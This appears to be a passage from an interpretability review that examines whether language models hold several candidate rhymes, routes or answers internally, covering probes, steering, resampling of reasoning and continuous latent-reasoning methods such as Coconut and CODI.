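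Finally, the studies define success differently. Lindsey and colleagues required a particular word, while the others mostly accepted any word with the right sound. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer between two particular words, "night" and "light", after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering at the line break changed a word's share of the endings by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered from one rhyme sound to another. So there is fairly good evidence that these two Gemma models settle on a sound before writing the line, but the evidence that a model chooses a specific word that early is strong only for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and only in some poems.

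### One sound or several words?

Only Lindsey and colleagues report two specific rhymes active at once in the same poem. "Rabbit" and "habit" have separate features, both active at the line break, so the case comes close to passing the test of readability. It would be stronger if a control showed that features for "orbit" and "exhibit" were inactive there. If those were active too, the features would represent a list of similar-sounding words rather than two serious candidates.

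Whether the network uses "habit" is less clear. The model switched to "habit" when "rabbit" was suppressed, but it could have found "habit" at the end of the line by searching for a rhyme in the usual way. Suppressing "habit" as well would distinguish the two explanations, if nothing else were injected. The experiment with "green" can't settle the matter because a third word took over. Lindsey and colleagues also describe no link by which "rabbit" weakens "habit", so there is no evidence that the two compete before the output.

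The results from open models fit a simpler arrangement, in which the network stores one sound and selects the word later. Gemma2 9B has a feature that responds to words that rhyme with "night". It is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when there is no rhyme left to complete. Qwen-3 represents the sound "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. A single "-ight" direction would make "night", "light" and "bright" all more likely, just as a direction for "Chinese city" would make both Shanghai and Guangzhou more likely.

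The probes can't distinguish between these arrangements. Ma and Rui trained theirs to predict the one word the model went on to write, and a probe that detects only "-ight" would still rank "night" and "light" near the top.

### A test for two rhymes at once

Gemma-3-27B is the natural model for such a test because it uses the line break and anyone can change its internal activity. The first step is to find opening lines after which it often ends the next line with either of two rhymes. Suppose we sample 500 continuations of the line about the forest path, and the next line ends with "night" 50% of the time, "light" 35%, "bright" 10% and other words 5%.

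The activity at the line break is the same in all 500 samples, because the model computes it before drawing the first word of the second line. The averaging problem therefore doesn't arise if each opening line is analysed separately. Because the activity is the same in every sample, it also can't have fixed the final word. The activity might contain both words, one of them, or only the sound.

The experiment could then go as follows:

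1. From other poems, take the average activity at the line break before lines that end in "night", and subtract the average before lines with other "-ight" endings. This gives a direction for "night" without the shared sound. Do the same for "light".
2. Train a separate yes-or-no probe for each word. Both should score higher after the forest line than a probe for "kite", which has the same sound but doesn't suit the poem. They should also score higher than they do after a line about a forest with a different rhyme.
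3. Remove one direction at the line break and let the model write the line another 500 times. As a control, remove a random direction of the same size.
4. Repeat the third step while blocking attention from the second line to the last word of the first, so that the model can't recover the rhyme from there.

The possible arrangements predict different results:

| The line break contains | Remove "night" | Remove "light" |
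|---|---|---|
| Only the sound "-ight" | No change | No change |
| The sound and "night" | Fewer lines end in "night" | No change |
| The sound and both words | Fewer lines end in "night" | Fewer lines end in "light" |

A rise in "light" after removing "night" would not show that the line break contained "light". If "night" disappeared and the other endings kept their proportions, "light" would rise from 35% to 70% anyway. The important test is whether removing "light", the less common ending, makes it even rarer.

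To test whether the candidates compete, an experimenter could also strengthen "night" at layer 33 and check, a few layers later, whether activity along the "light" direction has fallen. To find when the model settles on a rhyme, the experimenter could stop a sampled line after each word and have the model finish it 100 times. If the endings still vary after "And only stars gave off a" but not after the next word, the choice came very late. Probes at the same tokens would show whether the unused rhyme fades gradually or remains until the end. A tool that translates activity into text might also find candidates that the experimenter hadn't thought to test.

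A similar test would take less compute if it used questions that have two good answers with different articles. Maar and colleagues wrote some, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which allows "an elephant" or "a whale", but they used them only to test steering. Because the article comes directly before the noun, an experimenter can measure the scores of "a" and "an" at a single token without sampling whole lines. If removing "elephant" at the question mark lowers the score of "an", and removing "whale" lowers the score of "a" for the same question, the model was preparing both answers before it wrote either.

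## Routes the model did not take

A graph with several correct routes is a good test of whether a model represents answers it doesn't give, because the experimenter can work out every correct route in advance and add wrong ones that look similar. A model that writes one correct route may also have worked out others, or it may have followed one promising edge after another and ignored the rest of the graph.

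### Two correct routes and a decoy

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small 12-layer transformers to find routes from node 1 to node 2 in random graphs with numbered nodes. The prompt lists the edges in random order, as in this simplified example: "9 2, 1 7, 11 6, 7 3, 1 4, 6 2, 3 8, 4 9, 1 11:". Both "1 11 6 2" and "1 4 9 2" are correct. The route "1 7 3 8" is a decoy of the same length that ends at the wrong node. The real graphs also have side branches, and the numbers of the inner nodes change at random from graph to graph. Short routes have two nodes between start and goal, and long routes have four.

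Suppose the model answers "1 11 6 2". Ustaomeroglu and colleagues wanted to know whether its activity before the answer contains more information about the unused route, 1 4 9 2, than about the decoy. They measured this with mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, then $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y)$, so every logarithm in the sum is zero and the mutual information is zero. If $Y$ is one of two equally likely routes and $X$ always reveals which one, the mutual information is 1 bit.

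One can't estimate these probabilities from the raw activity, which comes to about 590,000 numbers for a typical short-route prompt. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to compress the activity for each graph into one of 256 codes, $Z_H$, and counted how often each code occurred with each route. They used only graphs that the model solved correctly, and reported the ratio

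$$\frac{I(Z_H; Z_{\text{unused}})}{I(Z_H; Z_{\text{decoy}})}$$

where the other two variables stand for the unused correct route and the decoy.

| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: accuracy | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict two tokens ahead as well | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the codes contain more information about the unused route than about the decoy. The decoy is a good control because its edges are also in the prompt, so a code that only reflected the list of edges should give a ratio of about 1.

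The ratio doesn't show how much information there is. A ratio of 7.6 could mean 0.76 bits against 0.10, or 0.0076 against 0.0010. Also, a code with 256 values can hold at most 8 bits, while naming the two inner nodes of a single short route takes about 9.3 bits. So the measurement can't show that the activity for any one graph contains two complete routes. It shows a statistical tendency over many graphs, and the averaging problem applies to it.

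The drop from 7.60 to 1.45 is also hard to interpret. For short routes, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed the whole route into a code. For long ones, they calculated the mutual information with each node separately and took the mean. Some of the drop could come from this change of method rather than the length of the routes.

### What training alone would produce

These models learned from examples in which the target could be either correct route. As with Olympia and Seattle, the training penalty is lowest when the model spreads its probability over both. To predict well after "1", the model must give both 11 and 4 a substantial probability and the decoy's first step, 7, almost none. This alone would push the ratio above 1, even if the model held only two candidate first steps and worked out the rest of a route after choosing one of them.

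Some evidence suggests that the models look more than one step ahead. On short routes, the activity before the answer contained more information about the second inner node of the route that the model wrote than about the first. But the second inner node is easy to find, because the goal has only two neighbours, the last nodes of the two correct routes. In the example, the edges "9 2" and "6 2" identify them. A model that works backwards from the goal would find both 9 and 6 before it chose a route, so information about the unused route could be a by-product of the search. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) found signs of such a backward search in other small transformers. In graphs with four or five branches, attention went to the target first and then traced the edges back towards the start, but graphs with two branches showed no clear pattern.

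A separate ratio for each node of the long routes would be more informative. A model could single out the first node because it matters for the next token, and the last because it is next to the goal. It is unlikely to single out the two middle nodes unless it has traced the route, so a ratio well above 1 for those nodes would be good evidence that it represents the whole route.

The accuracy on long routes also suggests that the model trained on next-token prediction did little of this. Each long graph has two correct routes and one decoy, so a model that picked one of the three at random and followed it perfectly would succeed two-thirds of the time. This model succeeded 60% of the time, so it may hardly have distinguished the correct routes from the decoy before starting a route, which would fit a ratio as low as 1.45.

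### Unused routes in chess and Sokoban

Mutual information can't show whether a network uses what it encodes about a route it doesn't take, because the measurement is made without changing the network's activity. Networks that play games provide better evidence of such use.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives every legal move a probability. Cruz collected 609 puzzles to study alternative lines of play. Corrupting the squares that matter for one line often made the network choose the other, and corrupting the alternative line's squares raised the odds of the main move. So the network uses both lines when it chooses a move. The result is weaker evidence of competition, because Cruz measured the odds of a move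 rather than each move's separate score.

Networks trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, show a more direct sign of competition. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reported that one such network sometimes revises its plan, but found no evidence that it holds several plans at once. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then identified parts of the network, called channels, that each represent one direction of movement. High activity in a channel at a given square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. The network extends pieces of a path forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and where two pieces conflict, the stronger one inhibits the weaker.

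This meets the strict definition of competition. Changing the channels for box movements also made the network take a different action in 86% of attempts. However, the candidates are pieces of a path, and the network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers several times before each move. Standard language models don't do this within a single token.

### Resampling a chain of thought

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers follows a route too, and each word can open or close others. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, devised a way to find out where these routes divide. They take one response and, at each token, have the model continue many times from that point, using the original token and its likeliest alternatives. The final answers give a distribution:

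$$o_t(k) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; q_t(k \mid w)$$

Here $p(w \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of writing $w$ at position $t$, and $q_t(k \mid w)$ is the share of continuations after $w$ that end in answer $k$. Suppose a model writes "profit" with probability 0.4 and "loss" with probability 0.6. If 90% of the continuations after "profit" and 5% of those after "loss" end in answer B, then B's share of all continuations is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39%. Once the model writes "loss", B's share falls to 5%.

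Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for this distribution in the activity of Llama-3.2 3B Instruct. In one of their questions, selling a book for 27.50 gives a 10% profit, and the book is then sold for 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is B, a 3% profit. Llama calculated the cost correctly but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and answered D, a 3% loss. Resampling showed that B was a likely outcome until the word "loss", where its share dropped sharply.

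To test whether the model could still be steered towards B, the researchers built a steering vector from 500 responses that ended in B and 500 that ended in another answer. They added it from a given token onwards, sampled ten continuations, and measured how much B's share of the answers rose above its share without steering. Steering worked fairly well before the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across token positions, the increase correlated with B's share without steering (R = 0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale).

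That correlation comes from this one question, and the average over four questions was 0.64. Zur and colleagues chose questions on which the model was unsure, where its most common answer appeared in four to six out of ten samples. The tokens of one response are not independent observations, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their preceding text. With ten continuations per token, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

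Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the activity before "loss" contained a route to B. The model might find such a route only as it writes the continuation. After "loss", the text points to the wrong answer, and a vector added to the activity has to counteract that text. The steering vector may also largely encode the answer's letter or wording rather than a route to it, because it comes from activity near the end of the responses, where the final answer has probably already appeared in the text.

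The drop at "loss" is probably real, because later work found similar jumps on many more questions. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) resampled two 8-billion-parameter models' responses to 100 multiple-choice questions. With few samples, the curves looked jagged, as if the model kept switching between answers. With hundreds of samples per position, they became smooth apart from a few sudden jumps. A share of 50% estimated from 20 samples has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 200 samples, so small wiggles in a curve based on few samples are poor evidence that the model was switching between answers.

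Uncertainty about the next token is also a poor guide to where these jumps occur. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning on a competition mathematics problem. At each of 128 line breaks, it estimated the chance of a correct final answer from 16 continuations. It then compared two ways of choosing ten points at which to resample. The first picked the points where the next token was most uncertain, and the second picked those where the model's reply changed most when it was interrupted with "So the final answer is". The changes in the chance of success added up to 0.44 at the first set of points and 1.56 at the second. Six of the ten points in the first set came after the outcome was already certain. At such points, a model may be uncertain only about how to phrase the same step.

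Resampling finds the routes that a model could still write, but each of them exists only once the model has written it. (A model that reasons in vectors instead of words could perhaps explore several at once.)

### The model's own activity and another model's

Zur and colleagues also tested whether the outcome distribution is readable directly from the activity. For ten algebra word problems, they trained linear probes to predict $o_t$ from the activity at token $t$. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

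$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_k o_t(k)\,\ln\frac{o_t(k)}{\hat o_t(k)}$$

where $\hat o_t$ is the probe's prediction. Always predicting equal shares gave a loss of 1.53, and always choosing the commonest answer gave 0.85. A probe on Llama's activity at layer 8 reduced the loss to 0.11.

Much of this success could come from the text. Anyone who reads "we can calculate the loss" can guess that the answer will be a loss. Zur and colleagues therefore gave the same text to another model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, and trained probes on its activity to predict Llama's answers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026), which uses a similar design, distinguishes public information, which any model can get from the text, from privileged information that only the model being studied has, such as whether it recalled a fact.

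The Gemma probe had a loss of 0.19 at the same layer, compared with 0.11 for the Llama probe. The Gemma probe achieved about 89% of the Llama probe's improvement over always choosing the most common answer, so most of the information was available from the text. The remaining gap is the evidence that Llama's activity contains information about its possible answers that is not in the text.

This evidence is thin. Gemma is the smaller model, so its probe could do worse simply because Gemma represents algebra less well. Running the test in both directions would help. If Gemma's activity predicts Gemma's answers better than Llama's activity does, each model has an advantage on its own answers. If Llama's activity predicts both models' answers better, Llama's advantage is not specific to its own answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a similar two-way comparison on a different task,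 training two 8-billion-parameter models to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

The probes' test was also easy because Zur and colleagues held out some tokens from training but not whole questions. A test token could therefore be right next to training tokens with almost the same outcome distribution, and a probe might only have to recognise whether the text had got past the word "loss". A baseline built from simple features of the text would show how much of the probes' performance such cues could explain. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten features such as length and completeness were at least as good as probes on a model's activity at predicting whether its written conclusions were correct.

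Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network represents several candidate answers. If the probe predicts 39% for B and 61% for D from a vector, that vector could contain both answers, or it could contain a single quantity, such as how doubtful the current approach looks, from which the probe has learned to calculate the percentages.

### Reconstruction by elimination

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to read a rejected route from the activity of a much larger model, Gemma-4-31B-it. The idea came from recordings of rats at a fork in a maze. Each prompt describes a graph with two opening actions, A and B, which lead through a series of states to rewards. The model replies with the letter of the better action. Sion recorded the activity at the last token before the reply and trained a probe to identify a state on the route the model was about to reject.

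Sion first planned to use the last state of the rejected route as the probe's target, but in all 300 trial graphs that state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a probe could identify it without any information about the route. Sion then switched to the second state along the rejected route, with six candidates to choose from.

In the main test, which was fixed in advance, the probe had to be right in both of two related graphs. It was right in both for 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% expected from random guessing. A baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%. But the probe's failure is weak evidence about rejected routes, because it also couldn't reliably identify states on the chosen route that the prompt explicitly named.

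Sion improved the probe by letting it compare activity before the reply with activity at the tokens where the model had read each state's name. The improved probe identified the rejected state in both graphs 68.8% of the time, which looks like strong evidence that the model represented a route it did not take.

A simpler explanation is that the probe found the rejected state by elimination. If the graph has only two states at the second step, Q on the chosen route and M on the rejected one, a probe that reads Q from the activity can identify M without any information about the rejected route. Sion built a control that predicted the state on the chosen route and then named the other one. It was right in both graphs 81.8% of the time, more often than the probe that predicted the rejected state directly.

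Any experiment with two known candidates can run into this problem. If a review's label must be "positive" or "negative", a probe that detects the winner can always identify the loser by elimination. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues largely avoided this because their graphs had many nodes with random numbers. Knowing that the model chose 11 and 6 rules out those two, but it doesn't identify 4 and 9, and it rules out just as much when the probe is looking for the decoy.

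### Paired worlds

Sion's next design put two candidates on the rejected side. The rejected branch now splits in two, and only one half leads to a reward. A second version of the graph swaps the halves. A simplified pair might look like this:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that come first | B → K, K → M, K → R | the same |
| Rules that differ | M → S, R → T | R → S, M → T |
| Where the halves end | S gives 4 points, T gives nothing | the same |
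| Model's choice | A, for 9 points | A, for 9 points |
| Right answer for the probe | M | R |

The probe has to identify which of M and R leads to the reward. Knowing that the model chose A no longer helps, because M and R are both on the rejected branch and the chosen branch is the same whichever one leads to the reward.

The activity at the candidates' names doesn't help the probe either, because the model first reaches "M" and "R" before the rules that differ between the two worlds. Sion checked that this activity was bit-for-bit identical in both. A decoder that has only this activity, the names and the model's choice must give the same answer in both worlds, so it will be right in exactly one. To do better than 50%, the probe needs information from the activity just before the reply.

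Sion also had to change how to score the probe. The original plan counted a pair as a success if the probe was right in both worlds, and took 25% as chance. But a probe with no information could succeed on 50% of pairs if it always gave opposite answers in the two worlds. Its answers would be either M then R, which is right both times, or R then M, which is wrong both times, and each would occur half the time. Its accuracy in single worlds would still be 50%, which is chance, so Sion used that measure instead.

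In a first run, the probe failed a basic check: it correctly predicted the first state on the chosen route only 40% of the time. With more training data and a different layer, it passed, identifying that state among twelve candidates 88.6% of the time. It also identified which half of the chosen branch led to the reward 75.6% of the time. For the rejected branch, its accuracy was 52.1%, with a 95% interval from 48.0% to 55.7%. The difference from 50% could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

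### Why the null result does not prove absence

The interval does not rule out a weak signal. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 groups of related graphs would have only about a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of 2 percentage points, and decided not to run it.

The checks that the probe passed all concern the chosen route. They show that the probe can read some states from the network's activity, but not that it could read a rejected route stored in another format. Sion also picked the layer where the probe best read the chosen route, and the best layer for the rejected route may be different.

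The information could also be at tokens the probe didn't cover. In World 1, the model gets the information that M leads to S from the rule "M → S", which comes after the names the probe uses and before the end of the prompt. The model could store the result at that rule and retrieve it later through attention, without copying it to the last token.

Another of Sion's results suggests that the location matters. When the rules that differ came before the candidates' names, accuracy for the rejected branch rose to 70.3%. The activity at "M" and "R" could now reflect which of them led to the reward, but the probe needed both this activity and the activity before the reply. A decoder that used only the names' activity reached 44.5%, and the best control reached 51.7%. So some information about the rejected route seems to be readable in this arrangement, and elimination can't explain it. However,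 Sion compared the probe with the controls after seeing the main results, and the controls might have done better if trained only on these graphs.

The chosen route may simply be easier to read. In 26 groups of graphs where the halves of the chosen branch were swapped and the activity at the names stayed identical, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the rejected branch. But Sion selected this small sample afterwards, and the two sets of graphs differ in other ways.

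The model may also not need to keep the rejected route. To choose A, it has to compute that B leads to fewer points, but it doesn't have to store whether B leads there through M or R. In the earlier graphs, simple probes could read both the model's choice and the difference in reward between the two actions very accurately. A network could compare the two actions by their rewards alone and discard the states in between. It would then represent the alternative as an option worth 4 points, and a probe for M or R would find nothing.

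## Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A language model that reasons in writing has to choose one word at each step, so its text follows a single line of reasoning. Some researchers feed a vector back into the model instead of a word, partly in the hope that one vector can carry several lines of reasoning at once.

### Feeding the vector back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar et al., December 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, a model picks a token, and its next input is that token's embedding, the vector that represents it. While a Coconut model is reasoning, its next input is instead the last layer's vector $h_t$, called a continuous thought. After a fixed number of these thoughts, the model goes back to writing words.

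GPT-2 learns in stages, starting with problems whose reasoning is fully written out. At stage $k$, thoughts replace the first $k$ written steps. The training penalty applies only to the remaining words, so a thought has to help predict those words but doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

Hao and colleagues tested this on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might state that every dax is a wug and every wug is a blicket, then ask whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. Solving one means finding a route, as in the problems given to ordinary transformers. In one puzzle, the first step from "Alex" could lead to "lempus", "sterpus", "zhorpus" or "grimpus". The researchers examined the model's thoughts by making it return to words early and recording the probability it gave each category. After one thought, "lempus" had the highest probability, 0.33.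 After two, "rorpus" had the highest, 0.87, although it follows from "grimpus", not "lempus". Hao and colleagues interpret this as a breadth-first search, which visits everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on.

These are output probabilities, though, and a spread-out output can come from a state that holds no separate candidates. Another result also weakens the interpretation. Coconut solved 97.0% of the puzzles, against 77.5% for GPT-2 with written reasoning, but a version that went through the same training stages with filler tokens in place of the thoughts solved 96.6%. The filler tokens are the same for every puzzle and carry nothing from one step to the next, so most of the improvement must come from the staged training. The thoughts made more difference on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where Coconut solved 34.1% and the filler version solved 24.1%.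 Written reasoning was still better there, at 42.9%.

### A weighted set in one vector

A single vector can mathematically store several weighted candidates, and some small transformers learn to do something like this from ordinary next-token training. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on text generated by simple random machines with a few hidden states. The best predictor of such text must track a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the text so far.

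One of their examples is a machine that repeatedly writes 0, then 1, then a random digit. Call its three states $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$. If the current belief is a row of probabilities $\eta$, then seeing a token $x$ changes it to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of writing $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator is the total probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to 1.

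An observer who starts with no information gives each state a probability of 1/3. After reading "10", the observer gives $S_0$ and $S_1$ a probability of 1/2 each. After "01", only $S_R$ is possible. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, so the observer makes the same prediction despite being certain of the state in only one of them. The digit after that is always 0 following "01", but is 0 only a quarter of the time following "10". Keeping track of both possible states therefore helps a model predict later digits well.

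Shai and colleagues found that a linear map could recover the belief state from the 64 numbers in the last layer of a transformer trained on Mess3, a machine with three hidden states and three tokens. The map still worked on the 80% of inputs not used to fit it, and the fit failed when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. So one vector contained a weight for each of the three candidate hidden states. However, in Mess3 different beliefs also lead to different next-token predictions, so the map may be recovering little more than the output probabilities.

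A second machine avoids this problem, because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). However, no single layer contained the belief states, and the researchers could read them only by joining the activity of all the layers. So neither machine clearly shows one vector holding candidates that go beyond the output. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformers use these representations to update their predictions.

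### Searching a graph by adding vectors

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with continuous thoughts could carry out a real breadth-first search. They chose the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that each thought is a sum over all the nodes reached so far:

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start, $|V_c|$ is the number of nodes in it, and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. The embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so dividing by $\sqrt{|V_c|}$ gives the thought a length of 1.

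Take a graph with the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, and suppose the model has to decide whether A leads to E or to G. The starting vector is $t_0 = u_A$. The search then takes two steps:

1. The first layer has already copied the two ends of each edge to a marker token that follows the edge in the prompt. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every edge that starts at a node it contains. Since it contains only A, it attends to A→B and A→C and adds B and C. The first thought is $t_1 = (u_A + u_B + u_C)/\sqrt{3}$.
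2. Multiplying $t_1$ by the embedding of A, B or C gives about 0.58, while multiplying it by that of F gives 0. The thought therefore attends to the four edges that start at A, B or C, and ignores F→G. This adds D and E. The MLP block removes any faint traces of other nodes and makes the remaining weights equal, so that $t_2 = (u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E)/\sqrt{5}$.

A further thought would change nothing, because there is nowhere left to go. To answer, the model compares options E and G with the last thought. E scores about 0.45 and G scores 0, so the model answers E.

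In this construction, B and C are separate candidates in one vector, and the network uses both. Removing C from $t_1$ would prevent E from ever appearing. The candidates don't compete, however. B's weight falls from 0.58 to 0.45 because of the rescaling, not because C suppresses it.

The theorem guarantees that such weights exist for any graph up to a chosen size if the prompt and thoughts fit within a fixed maximum length, exactly one of the two options is reachable, and there are enough thoughts to cover the longest distance in the graph. The embeddings must also be at right angles to each other, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. GPT-2 has far fewer dimensions than tokens, so it could satisfy this only approximately. The best known method for written reasoning in a transformer with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes, but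 there may be a faster one, so the theorem doesn't prove that written reasoning is slower.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA in which every node is one token. It solved nearly all the puzzles, while a 12-layer model that reasoned in words solved 83%. At the second thought, edges from reachable nodes received an average attention score of 0.71, and edges from unreachable nodes received 0.03. The thoughts also resembled the embeddings of reachable nodes more than those of other nodes. Unlike in the proof, the weights weren't equal. Edges on the correct route scored 1.72 at the same step, so the network seems to give promising nodes more weight while keeping others. These figures are averages over many graphs, and the researchers examined the thoughts without changing them.

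### Mixing words in an ordinary model

A simpler method, called soft thinking, needs no training at all. At each step of its reasoning, the model takes the probabilities it has given to the possible next tokens and uses them to average the tokens' embeddings:

$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

If "profit" has a probability of 0.6 and "loss" has 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "profit" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "loss". This input contains both words, but the model might continue reasoning from both or proceed as if the input were only "profit".

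Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that soft thinking mostly follows a single line of reasoning. They tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Soft thinking scored 77.1% on average, almost the same as always writing the most probable token (77.0%) and lower than ordinary sampling (81.3%).

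To see why, Wu and colleagues examined nearly a million reasoning steps by one of the models, QwQ-32B. At each step they ran the model with the mixed input, with only the most probable token, and with only the second most probable. The predictions from the mixture were nearly identical to those from the top token alone and often completely different from those from the second token.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the mixtures contained hardly any of the second token. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) measured an average entropy of 0.18 nats for QwQ-32B's mixtures, about the same as a 96% to 4% mixture of two tokens. The more even mixtures usually combined prepositions or punctuation marks, not different ways to solve the problem.

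A second experiment by Wu and colleagues addresses this objection. They picked steps where the top two tokens led to very different predictions and set the tokens' weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. Then they applied the logit lens at each layer and compared the mixture's top ten predictions, enough to fit both sets of five, with the top five for each token alone. In the first two or three layers, the overlap with both sets grew. After that, the first token's five predictions all entered the mixture's top ten, while the second token's dropped out, apart from some that the two sets shared. So the model seems to carry both tokens briefly and then drop one. The second token could still have some influence below the top ten, but clearly less than the first.

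Adding random noise to the mixing weights raised the average score to 82.0%, slightly above ordinary sampling. The noise sometimes gives a different token the largest weight, so the improvement doesn't require the model to follow two reasoning paths at once.

### Readable or used?

Soft thinking could fail simply because the models never trained on mixtures. Coconut and another method, *CODI* (2025), do train models to reason in vectors. CODI trains one network to write its reasoning in words, as a teacher, and at the same time to reason in vectors, as a student. An extra training penalty pushes the student's activity at a key token towards the teacher's.

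Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of these models so far in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained Coconut, CODI and a filler-token version of Coconut from GPT-2, then removed the thoughts or filler tokens at test time.

| Model | ProsQA: with thoughts | ProsQA: removed | Arithmetic: with thoughts | Arithmetic: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
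| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

None of these models needs its thoughts to solve ProsQA, the task on which Hao and colleagues saw a search. The filler-token version also showed the supposed signs of a search, with probability concentrating on the right nodes step by step. A model might still use its thoughts when they are present and switch to another method when they are missing. To check this, Aswal and colleagues copied the thoughts from one puzzle into the model's run on another, but this made the model no more likely to give the first puzzle's answer.

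The thoughts do matter on arithmetic, but there they rarely contain several candidates. Aswal and colleagues found that, in every model, a single thought rarely decoded to two or more of a problem's intermediate results. The signs of parallel candidates therefore appear mainly on the task where the thoughts are unnecessary.

The thoughts in arithmetic problems look more like ordinary working. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found that a CODI model solving three-step problems stored the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of its six thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, could decode a complete correct chain of working from the thoughts in up to 65–93% of correctly solved problems. For a question about three 10-minute crosswords and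 eight 5-minute sudokus, one Coconut model's thoughts decoded to 30, then 40, then 70, which are successive steps towards one answer. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), another study of CODI, used activation patching to show that the network uses such intermediate values on tasks with two or three steps. With seven steps, only the last intermediate value was easy to read.

The best evidence for rival answers in a trained model comes from yes-or-no questions. Li, Bai and colleagues (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026) selected questions that Coconut and CODI models sometimes answered "yes" and sometimes "no". They scored each thought by the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so a score near 0.5 means both have strong support. One answer was well ahead from early on when they scored the two in the model's usual answer format. But when they read the thought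 in a separate, specially written context, both answers kept substantial support until the last step, when the score fell.

Li and colleagues take this to mean that the model can still hold the alternative after its output favours one answer. But a reading that contained no information about the question would also give 50% to each answer, and so get the highest possible score. A control with thoughts from unrelated questions would help rule this out. To show that the model uses the weaker answer, one would also have to remove that answer from a thought and see whether the model gives it less often.

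Only models trained from scratch seem both to hold several candidates and to depend on their vector "thoughts" for accuracy. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small Coconut models from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA. At the intermediate steps, the right next node had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours kept a sizeable share. Removing the thoughts lowered a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. In pretrained models of several sizes, removing them lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point, and the final answer was more probable than any other node from the first step onward.

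The fall to 13.8% is suspicious, however, because guessing between two options would give 50%. These models learned to output the first node on the route after one thought, the second after two, and so on. With no thoughts, the model may output a node from the wrong part of the route. If so, accuracy could depend heavily on the number of thoughts even if their content didn't matter.

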